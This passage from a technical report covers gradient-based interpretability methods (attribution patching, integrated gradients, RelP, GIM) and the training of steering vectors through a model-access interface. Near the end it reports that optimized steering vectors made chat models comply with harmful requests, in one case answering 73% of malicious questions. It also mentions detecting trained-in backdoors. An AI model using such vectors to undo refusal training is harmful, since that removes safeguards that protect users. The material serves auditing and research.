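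EAP-IG's advantage was mainly in picking out the top 50 or so edges, not in consistently smaller errors when estimating patching effects. Its scores correlated better with the exact ones (above 0.8 on every task), but its ranking of all edges was worse. On the larger GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG again did better wherever the results visibly differed.

The most important result for interface design is in an appendix, where Hanna and colleagues also averaged just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat this simple average on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement. Both gradients come from ordinary text, so a researcher with a text-only interface may be able to get most of EAP-IG's benefit. Still, the average doesn't account for how the gradient changes between the endpoints. For the saturating function,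 it happens to give the right answer at x = 2, but at x = 3 it gives 1.5, when the true change is still 1.

### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated gradients to build circuits from autoencoder features instead of heads and neurons. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and integrated over activations in ten steps. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integration greatly improved those estimates.

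The autoencoders missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues keep this error as a separate node in the circuit, with its own score. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat favors the features, because one error node is an entire vector. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely reduced performance.

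They also used a circuit to correct a classifier. They trained the classifier to recognize professions on data where gender predicted the profession perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. A person inspected the features in its circuit, and the researchers removed those the person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and then to 93.1% after further training on the original data. This experiment had no corrupted prompt, so they used zero as the baseline for each feature.

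As with attribution patching, the service does not need the autoencoder to score features between two prompts. Blending all the features and the error together is the same as blending the activation, so the service only has to return the gradient averaged over the blended activations.

Integration over activations is still a method for small models. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), which adapts feature circuits to tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt, describes plain attribution patching as the approximation used in practice.

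### Paths that avoid flat regions

Many steps on a straight path can fall where the gradient is close to zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed this for an edge in GPT-2 small, where the gradient was nearly zero along the first and last fifths of the line. Their method uses the model's gradients to choose each point. It starts from the clean activation, and each step moves in the direction that most rapidly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output for the corrupted activation.

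On the task about who received an object, with 97.5% of edges removed, faithfulness was 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for plain edge attribution patching. The run times were 232.5, 49.7 and 12.6 seconds, respectively. On the task about years, where EAP-IG already scored 97.6%, the gain was only 2.2 points.

The method warrants caution. It averages the gradients along its curved path but multiplies them by the straight-line difference between the endpoints, so completeness doesn't hold in general. Every step has the same length, and the update rule doesn't guarantee that the last one lands on the corrupted activation. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. All the tests used GPT-2 models.

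The method also needs a more flexible interface because the researcher can't list the points in advance. Either the researcher sends a new activation after seeing each gradient, or the server runs the whole loop with an output-distance objective that a fixed-loss interface wouldn't offer.

| Method | What the researcher sends | Backward passes for GPT-2 small, five steps where relevant |
|---|---|---|
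| Plain attribution patching | Two prompts | 1 |
| Average of the two ends | Two prompts | 2 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Two prompts and values of α | 5 |
| Conductance | Two prompts and values of α | 5 |
| Integration over activations | Two prompts, sites and values of α | 185 |
| EAP-GP | New activations at each step, or a request for the full loop | 10 |

### How stable are the circuits?

A better gradient estimate doesn't guarantee a repeatable circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varied across prompts by about half its mean. For plain edge attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the mean. So the approximation causes only part of the instability.

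They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both circuits. The average was 0.561 across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. At that average, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

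The choice of method mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some combinations of estimator and averaging rule produced circuits whose Jaccard index with the typical circuit was below 0.1. But on two of the three tasks, most of the circuits disagreed with the full model on around 70% or more of prompts, so some of the low overlap may be between circuits that had all failed.

Conductance helps somewhat. Wu and colleagues tested it on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, and found that its circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness. But the circuits still depended on wording. In GPT-2 small, subject-verb prompts fell into two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive than resampling, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. They compared circuits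 for whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, which may explain the difference.

A circuit's size also depends heavily on how faithful it has to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used EAP-IG with five steps on a version of GPT-2 small given further ordinary training. On the task about who received an object, 1,000 edges were enough for 85% faithfulness, but 95% took 16,000, about half the model's edges. A service that returned only the few hundred highest scores would be useless for reaching 95%.

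The interface should also return scores for each prompt separately. A researcher can then resample the prompts and recompute the averages a hundred times without requesting another gradient. For 1,000 prompts and all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the scores take up about 65 megabytes at 16-bit precision.

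## Changing the backward pass and taking second derivatives

A correct gradient can still be a poor guide to attribution because it describes the effect of a tiny change to one activation, whereas patching makes a large change and testing a circuit makes thousands of large changes at once. Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging gradients over more points. Other methods change the rules of the backward pass or take second derivatives. Researchers can rebuild several of these methods from ordinary gradients if the interface also supports interventions.

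### Holding parts of the model constant

Normalization illustrates the problem. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), with one component contributing (3, 0) and another (0, 4), and normalization divides the stream by its length, 5. The objective is the first entry after normalization, 0.6. Removing the first component lowers this to 0, a change of −0.6. The gradient at the stream is (0.128, −0.096), so attribution patching estimates −3 × 0.128 = −0.384. The estimate is too small in magnitude because the gradient includes the effect of the stream getting shorter, which enlarges what remains of the first entry, but nothing remains of that entry after a full removal.

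With a stop-gradient on the length, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0) and the estimate is −0.6, which is exact. But the stop-gradient can hide a real effect. Removing the second component shortens the stream to 3, which raises the objective from 0.6 to 1. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 0.384 for this change, close to the true 0.4, while the gradient with the stop-gradient gives 0.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) uses stop-gradients throughout the model. It keeps attribution patching's formula and its two forward passes and one backward pass, but computes the gradient using different rules. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass a network's output backwards so that the scores at every layer add up to the same total. Ordinary gradients often break this property. In the example above, they give the two components estimates of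 −0.384 and 0.384, which sum to zero.

| Operation | What RelP treats as constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The scale that divides the stream | No rescaling effects |
| Attention | The attention weights | Gradients flow only through values |
| GELU or SiLU activation | The gate that multiplies the input | The slope becomes output divided by input |
| Product of two branches in a gated MLP | Half of the product | The gradient is half as large |

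GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, multiplies its input x by a gate Φ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −1, its output is −0.159 and its slope is −0.083. If a patch raises x to 0, the output rises by 0.159, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.083. Treating the gate as constant makes the slope 0.159 and the prediction exact.

The half-rule corrects for double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) illustrates this with a query of 4x and a key of 5x. At x = 3 these are 12 and 15, and their product is 180, so setting x to 0 reduces the product by 180. The gradient of the product is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360. This is twice the true effect because it counts x once through the query and again through the key, although both go to 0 together. The half-rule halves the estimate to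 the correct value of 180.

However, halving is exact here only because the replacement value is zero. If x falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, but the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved one is 60. The GELU rule has the same limitation, so these rules are better suited to removing an activation than to swapping in a similar one from a closely matched prompt. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may feed mainly into the query and hardly at all into the key, in which case it needs little or no halving.

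Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from the task about who received an object, using eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A few very bad estimates can greatly lower a correlation, so these figures may exaggerate the difference for a typical layer. RelP also did better on the residual stream, but its advantage on attention outputs was smaller. In sparse feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP used a single backward pass and matched the faithfulness of integrated gradients with ten steps.

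The two methods can also agree closely on which neurons matter. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B were the same. But RelP can't explain why a head attends to one token instead of another, because its attention rule gives every query and key a score of zero.

### Removing one layer at a time

GradDrop, the part of AtP* that changes the backward pass, addresses the cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Kramár and colleagues break it up as follows:

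1. Run one backward pass per layer, each time setting the gradient at that layer's output to zero so that nothing flows back through it.
2. Compute every component's score from each pass.
3. Add up the absolute values of each component's scores and divide by the number of layers minus one.

In the earlier example, a direct effect of 10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9 gave a total of 0.1 instead of the true 1. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through just one of them. The pass that removes this layer gives a score of 10, the pass that removes the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.1 each. These scores add up to 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component is no longer at the bottom of the ranking.

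GradDrop's backward passes all start from the same forward run, but an 80-layer model needs 80 of them. Kramár and colleagues highlight three components that ranked very low until GradDrop moved them up. The direct effect was about 5 times the total effect for one and about 12 times for another, as cancellation between direct and indirect effects would predict, but the third had no direct effect.

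### Attention self-repair

Attention can also make important components look unimportant, even without opposing positive and negative effects. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is about 0.991. If a researcher masks the first token, the softmax moves most of its weight to the second, and the output is still about 0.982. Masking both tokens reduces it to 0. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair.

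The gradient misses the first token's importance for the same reason. Let s(j) be the attention weight on token j, and g(j) the gradient of the objective at that weight. The gradient at the attention score is

s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

where the sum runs over the other tokens. If two tokens carry the same information, their g values are equal and their terms disappear. What remains comes from tokens that get almost no weight. In the example, with the head's output as the objective, the gradient at the first token's score is only 0.0045.

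GIM (gradient interaction modifications), a method by Edin and colleagues, changes the softmax only in the backward pass. It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly, and uses the derivative of the resulting softmax. This raises the gradient in the example to 0.0148, about 3.3 times its unmodified value. GIM also holds the normalization scale constant and halves the gradient at three products: query times key, attention weight times value, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

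Self-repair seems to be common. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. The choice of temperature is less well supported. They chose it by testing values on one model and two datasets, and they acknowledge that GIM naively assumes an upstream change will affect all the interacting attention scores.

### Which rules find better circuits?

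The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method's scores identify useful circuits. It builds circuits from the highest-scoring parts of the model, at sizes from 0.1% to 100%, and uses the logit difference to measure each circuit's faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

Edin and colleagues tested attribution methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The average CPR was 0.93 for edge attribution patching (EAP), 1.56 for EAP-IG on inputs, and 2.13 for GIM. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that work against the answer, which makes its logit difference larger than the full model's. On a companion metric, which penalizes any departure from the full model and ranks edges by absolute score, GIM was only comparable to EAP-IG.

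Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that CPR depends mostly on large circuits, since half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the model. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They propose another metric, compactness, which is the share of prompts where the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Small circuits therefore count for much more. They scored whole heads and MLP layers instead of edges:

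| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

AttnLRP is similar to RelP but lets gradients through the attention weights and halves the gradients at both attention products. Arora and colleagues also tried letting gradients through without the halving, which raised RelP's CPR only to 0.85, so most of AttnLRP's advantage seems to come from the halving. GIM's softer softmax brought no further gain here. AtP*, which includes GradDrop, stayed within 0.03 of its simpler version wherever Arora and colleagues ran both.

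Matryoshka attribution gets the best results without changing the backward pass. It gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of its current activation and its activation on the corrupted prompt. It adjusts them all by gradient descent, at randomly chosen circuit sizes, to preserve the answer. Scoring heads and MLP layers took 500 training steps per task, each with one ordinary backward pass. The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard for edges, where the runner-up scored 1.95. It trains on almost the same quantity that CPR measures, which partly explains the size of its lead. It barely beat integrated gradients on compactness.

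### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang keep the true gradient g and add the next term of the Taylor expansion, the one that attribution patching drops. With d and H as before, the corrected estimate is

d · g + ½ d · (Hd)

The matrix H would be enormous, but only the vector Hd matters. A program can compute it in two steps:

1. Run an ordinary backward pass to get g, keeping a record of how the program computed it.
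2. Take the dot product d · g, treat d as a constant, and run a second backward pass to differentiate this number with respect to a.

The second pass returns the Hessian-vector product Hd. In the earlier example, L = a² and patching moves a from 3 to 1, so d = −2. The gradient is g = 2a, so d · g = −4a, which is −12 at a = 3. The derivative of d · g with respect to a is Hd = −4. The second-order correction is ½ d · Hd = ½ × (−2) × (−4) = 4. Adding it to the first-order estimate of −12 gives −8, the true effect.

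The answer is exact because the third derivative of a² is zero. With L = a³ and a patch from 1 to −1, the true effect is −2. The first-order estimate is −6 and the corrected estimate is 6, so the correction increases the error. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and correcting each gives 0. In general, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/n² for n steps.

Zhang and Wang observed both behaviours in language models. On the task about who received an object, the error for the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.78% to 8.42% with one step and 3.54% with five. On the same task, one step raised Pythia-410M's error from 22.34% to 47.48%, and five steps reduced it to 18.03%. The error fell much less on prompts about facts, where even five steps only reduced Llama's from 53.19% to 48.69%.

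They also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate. For a² it is 4/12, or 0.33, just above their suggested warning threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with relative errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Computing the score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the single-step correction, so it saves little computation. It is probably most useful for deciding which components need several steps or an exact patch.

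The amount of computation depends on whether researchers correct components separately or together. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components and extracting each one's share. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching. But a combined product also includes interactions between components. If L = a × b and both inputs change by 1, patching either input alone needs no correction, yet the combined product assigns each a correction of ½. A service should therefore let researchers choose which activations the vector d covers.

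Second derivatives may add little for someone who can already request gradients at blended activations. With ten backward passes per head, Zhang and Wang's five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients tied statistically on seven of nine tasks. The correction was better on the other two by less than half a percentage point. For autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 small, the plain estimates already correlated at 0.9996 or higher with exact patching.

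### Isolated effects and joint effects

Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. When GPT-2 had to identify who received an object, GIM's error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. These findings appear to contradict the benchmark results.

Zhang and Wang compare each score with the effect of patching one component alone, while the benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit at once. In the self-repair example, hiding the first token alone changes the head's output by about 0.009, so a large score for that token is an error by Zhang and Wang's measure. But a circuit that leaves out both tokens loses the answer, so the large score is useful by the benchmark's measure.

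GIM also beat plain attribution patching when Arora and colleagues scored whole components, so the difference doesn't seem to be mainly one between edges and components, although Zhang and Wang describe it that way. In the same tests, even exact patching of one component at a time had an average CPR 0.17 below GIM's. Measuring each component's isolated effect perfectly therefore doesn't necessarily produce the best circuit.

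Better estimates of individual components still help. On six combinations of model and task that both papers report, EAP averages 1.08 in Zhang and Wang's tests and their five-step correction averages 1.90, while GIM averages 2.53 in Edin and colleagues' tests. GIM isn't always worse on individual components. On another of Zhang and Wang's measures, which covers heads in Pythia-410M more broadly, its error was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for plain attribution patching.

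The isolated effect suits researchers who want to know what one head does, while the joint effect matters more to those who want a small circuit that works by itself. Researchers can't choose between the two if an interface offers only one set of backward rules.

### What the interface has to offer

The most useful feature is a small extension of the blended interventions described earlier. The service replaces a tensor with

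α × (current value) + (1 − α) × (stored value)

and lets gradients flow through the current value while treating the stored value as a constant. If the stored value comes from the same run, the forward pass doesn't change, but the gradient through that tensor is multiplied by α.

Setting α to 0 gives a stop-gradient, and setting it to ½ gives the half-rule. GradDrop requires α = 0 at one layer's output at a time. This matches Kramár and colleagues' observation that zeroing a layer's gradient is equivalent to patching in its clean output. The same feature supports Matryoshka attribution if the stored value comes from the corrupted prompt instead and each component can have its own α. The researcher can compute the gradient with respect to each α as a dot product and run the optimizer locally.

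This works only at sites that the service exposes. RelP and GIM need the normalization scale, attention scores, attention weights, head outputs and the product inside a gated MLP. RelP also needs the activation's gate, which standard code usually computes inside a single operation and never stores. The developer would have to split that operation or offer the rule as a built-in option.

GIM's softer softmax is harder to imitate. A researcher could request the gradient at the attention weights, apply the new derivative locally and send the result back as a cotangent at the attention scores. But each layer's modified gradient affects the layers before it, so an 80-layer model would need about 80 requests in sequence. A built-in rule avoids these repeated requests. Developers should let researchers set the rule for each type of operation separately, because methods combine the rules differently.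 For example, RelP holds the GELU gate constant, but GIM doesn't.

Some research needs many of these modified backward passes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which builds attribution graphs of model failures, starts passes from internal hidden states as well as the output, and batches them to reduce the number of passes. The interface should therefore support the same backward rules for any starting cotangent.

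For second derivatives, the server must keep the record of the first backward pass and use attention code that can be differentiated twice, which many fast implementations can't. Researchers can approximate the result from two ordinary gradients:

Hd ≈ (gradient at a + εd − gradient at a) / ε

For L = a² with ε = 0.01, the gradients are 5.96 and 6, which gives −4, as before. Precision matters because the two gradients are close. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds 5.96 to about 5.969, which changes the answer to −3.1. Zhang and Wang kept gradients at 32 bits throughout. They also found that the finite-difference version failed on the Pythia-410M task where a single correction overshot, but not on tasks with smaller activation changes.

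| Feature | Methods | Can researchers imitate it with ordinary gradients and interventions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient at a named site | RelP, GIM, GradDrop | Yes, by overwriting the site with its own value as a constant |
| Half-rule | RelP, GIM, AttnLRP | Yes, with a half-and-half blend at the product |
| Softer softmax derivative | GIM | Only if they can also supply cotangents, with about one request per layer |
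| Derivative of a gradient | Hessian-vector correction | Approximately, from gradients at two nearby activations |

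## Training steering vectors: gradients for a vector the researcher adds

Researchers also use gradients to change what a model does. A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to an activation, usually the residual stream at one layer, while the model runs. It changes the model's behaviour without changing any weights, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding it.

A researcher can compute a steering vector without gradients by recording activations on two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. A vector trained by gradient descent often steers the model more strongly, but training it requires the interface to accept a vector and return its gradient hundreds or thousands of times in a row.

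### The training loop

1. The researcher chooses a site and starts with v at zero or a small random vector.
2. The researcher sends v and a batch of examples. The service runs the model forward and adds v at the site, at every chosen token position.
3. The service computes the objective, runs the backward pass as far as the site, and returns the gradient for v.
4. The researcher updates v locally, usually with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients.
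5. The researcher sends the new v with the next batch, and so on.

The gradient for v is a simple sum. Suppose the service adds αv at position t of example n, where α is a number that sets the strength, and let g(n, t) be the gradient of the objective at the activation just after the addition. If v changes by a small vector d, each of these activations changes by αd, so the objective changes by roughly the sum of αd · g(n, t). Therefore

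gradient for v = α Σ g(n, t)

where the sum runs over every position and example where the service added the vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, derive the same rule for a single activation. Each g(n, t) already includes effects that travel through attention to later positions.

Take, for example, a stream with two entries at each of three token positions. The researcher wants to raise an objective equal to the first entry at position 1 times the second entry at position 3, plus the second entry at position 2. Without steering, the objective is 1 × 3 + 2 = 5.

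| Position | Activation before steering | Gradient when v = (0, 0) | Gradient when v = (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3.2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.3) |
| Sum | | (3, 2) | (3.2, 2.3) |

With α = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first update moves v to (0.3, 0.2), and the objective rises to 1.3 × 3.2 + 2.2 = 6.36. The next update needs the gradient in the last column, which can be computed only with v added.

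Returning only the sum of the gradients saves a lot of bandwidth. For 12 responses of 200 tokens each and a stream 8,192 entries wide, the per-token gradients take up about 79 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and their sum takes up 33 kilobytes.

The researcher can also use the sum to train the strength α locally, since the derivative with respect to α is v · Σ g(n, t). *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains α and v together in this way to avoid a search over strengths after training, which takes hundreds of sampled responses for each vector.

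Some research needs the gradient from each token separately. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, measured how well the gradients from different tokens agree in direction. The average cosine similarity was about 0.019 at lower and middle layers and 0.14 near the output. A service should offer both per-token gradients and their sums, because this analysis is impossible with sums alone.

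### What the service has to support

The interface must let a researcher add v to the activations and compute gradients at the same site in the same call. A service that computed gradients only on unmodified text could supply only the first update, because later updates need the gradient with v added. With write access alone, the researcher could estimate the gradient by changing one entry of v at a time, but this would take 8,192 extra forward passes per update in the example above.

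The researcher also needs to choose which token positions to add v to. Many methods add it at every token of the prompt and response, but Bao and colleagues got better results by adding it only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

Calls within a run can't go in parallel, since each update depends on the one before it. Published settings give an idea of how many a run takes:

| Method | Training pairs | Pairs per batch | Passes through the data | Updates |
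|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO, for a power-seeking persona | 642 | 4 | 20 | About 3,200 |
| RePS, for one concept | 72 | 6 | 18 | 216 |

The BiPO settings come from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and the RePS settings come from Wu and colleagues. If each call took two seconds, the BiPO run would take about 107 minutes and the RePS run about 7 minutes.

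Tuning multiplies the number of updates. Wu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of layer, batch size, learning rate, training length and dropout for each method on the smaller models. The combinations average 108 updates each, so a full search takes about 7,800 updates for each concept it includes. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

A researcher can save compute by trying fewer layers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) searched nine layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and seven of an 8-billion-parameter one, and found, as earlier work had, that middle layers steer best. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a score to guide the choice of layer, based on how well the activations for the two kinds of response separate at each one. The score uses activations the researcher has already collected,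 so it needs no gradients or further forward passes.

When the training text is fixed, the activations reaching the site stay the same throughout the run, so the server can store them once and run only the later layers, forward and backward.

Finally, the model has to stay the same between calls. Adam's running averages carry information from earlier updates, so replacing the model mid-run would mix gradients of two different functions. Some objectives also compare the steered model with log-probabilities stored at the start of the run. Training therefore requires the stable versions that Bucknall and Trager asked for, as does repeating someone else's experiment.

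### Raising the likelihood of a target text

The simplest objective is the log-probability of a response that shows the desired behaviour. The service feeds the model the prompt and the target response, adds v, and sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens.

A steering vector can be trained on a single example. Subramani and colleagues (2022) found a separate vector for each sentence that made a model reproduce that sentence almost perfectly. Such a vector may be useless for anything else. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-shot optimized steering vectors mediate safety-relevant behaviors in LLMs*, also optimize on a single example, but they study vectors that affect behaviour more broadly. One-shot training uses tiny batches but requires the same sequence of interface calls. It also makes testing on other prompts essential, because a high likelihood for the training text shows only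 that the optimizer worked.

### Preferring one response to another

BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), the method of Cao and colleagues, trains on pairs of responses to the same question. One response shows the target behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Let T be the change that steering makes to the log-probability of the target response, and O the change it makes to that of the opposite response. The loss is

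−log σ(β(T − O))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and β is 0.1. Before training, T and O are both 0 and the loss is 0.693. If steering raises the target's log-probability by 8 and lowers the other's by 2, the loss falls to 0.313.

The method randomly adds or subtracts v at each update. When it subtracts v, the two responses swap roles. This trains −v to produce the opposite behaviour, so one vector can steer in either direction.

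Wu and colleagues argue that BiPO works less well when the desired behaviour is very unlikely, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, because it compares the steered model with the unsteered one. Their alternative, RePS (reference-free preference steering), compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token under steering. It uses the unsteered model only to set a weight, which favours the desired response more heavily when that response is unlikely without steering.

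RePS also trains for suppression, and this part breaks the simple sum. Instead of subtracting v, it removes whatever positive component each activation h has along v:

h ← h − (max(0, h · v) / |v|²) v

The size of the change now depends on h, so the gradient for v depends on both h and g at every position. The researcher needs separate values of h and g for each position, unless the service offers this operation built in.

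### Reinforcement learning on sampled text

A researcher who can score responses but has no target text can train the vector with reinforcement learning. The steered model generates several answers to a question, and the update makes the better ones more likely. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average from each reward gives weights of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The update follows the sum of the four log-probability gradients, each multiplied by its weight. The widely used GRPO algorithm also rescales the weights.

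The service therefore has to generate text with the current v added, as well as return gradients. It also has to assign the same probabilities when generating text as when computing gradients, or the weights will apply to answers from a slightly different model.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The vectors improved accuracy about as much as training the full model did in nearly all combinations of model and dataset. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors with a GRPO-like objective and then used interpretability tools to study how they work.

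Cai and colleagues tested the same idea indirectly. They trained one fixed vector at each chosen layer to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning, and recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. The method did much worse when the model to imitate had been trained another way and its outputs differed more from the base model's. Single vectors also did poorly near the output, though the gradients there were as large as in early layers, so a weak training signal was not the cause. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results at all four late layers they tested.

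### Changing later activations as much as possible

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, use no target, no preferences and no reward. They add a vector of fixed length at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is

D(v) = Σ |z(t, v) − z(t, 0)|²

where z(t, v) is the later activation at position t when the early layer receives v. If the later layer receives three times the first entry of a two-entry vector and the second entry unchanged, then D = 9v₁² + v₂² at each position. Among vectors of length 1, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the largest effect. In a real model the relationship is far more complicated, and different random starting points lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner hope that these correspond to different behaviours the model already has.

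The objective is computed from the later layer's activations rather than the model's output, so the backward pass starts at that layer, with the cotangent 2(z(t, v) − z(t, 0)), and ends at the earlier one. When v is zero, the cotangent and the resulting gradient are also zero, so training has to start from a nonzero vector. The researcher needs the later activations, with and without v, and either a built-in distance objective or a way to supply the cotangent.

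On Qwen-1.8B, a small model, a vector trained on one arithmetic prompt raised accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. On Qwen-14B-Chat, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single harmful request. Most only made the model rephrase its refusal, but some made it comply, and others led it to treat the request as part of a fantasy game. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording.

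Most of this evidence is examples that Mack and Turner picked out and read, so it is little guide to how often the method works. The vector's length also needs tuning, since a vector that is too short does nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish. The method failed to find some subtler backdoors, which are behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into the model. But unusually, it needs neither examples nor a description of the behaviour, which makes it attractive to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

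### Does training beat a difference of means?

The main alternative to training is the difference of means:

v = average activation on responses with the behaviour − average activation on responses without it

Computing the difference of means needs one forward pass per response and no gradients, but the result may include directions that have little effect on the output. Suppose the two averages differ by (10, 1), but later layers use only the second entry. The difference of means points almost entirely along the first entry, while the gradient points along the second.

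AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards specific concepts, provides the largest comparison. A language model scores each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues report these averages over 500 concepts per column:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
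|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Likelihood of target text | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Written prompt, no vector | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Vectors trained on likelihood scored more than twice as high as the difference of means in every column. The difference-of-means scores come from an earlier study with slightly different training data, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

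Training with gradients doesn't guarantee a good vector: BiPO scored lower than the difference of means in three of the four columns. Bao and colleagues report even lower scores, 0.072 and 0.024, for vectors trained on likelihood with α fixed at 1. Wu and colleagues varied α at random during training, which seems to account for most of the difference. When Bao and colleagues trained α along with v, the vectors trained on likelihood scored 0.736 on the smaller model at layer 10 and 0.821 on the larger one at layer 20.

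BiPO looks much better in the tests by Cao and colleagues, which involve personas, truthfulness and refusals. With the BiPO vector, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 73% of malicious questions. It answered none without steering, and none with either of two vectors computed from activation differences. An auditor who had tried only those two vectors would have concluded that the model's refusals withstood steering. BiPO may do better here partly because answering a harmful question is less improbable for a model than mentioning a bridge in a programming answer, so the comparison with the unsteered model does less damage.

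It is less clear what a trained vector's success shows about the original model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* adopts the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. If that's right, the 73% reflects an ability that refusal training had hidden. But the training examples also carry information about the target behaviour, and the optimizer can find activations that no prompt would produce. A successful vector also isn't unique, so it shouldn't count as *the* direction for a behaviour. Cai and colleagues trained eight vectors in turn on a science task, each orthogonal to all earlier ones, and the eighth still reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the first.

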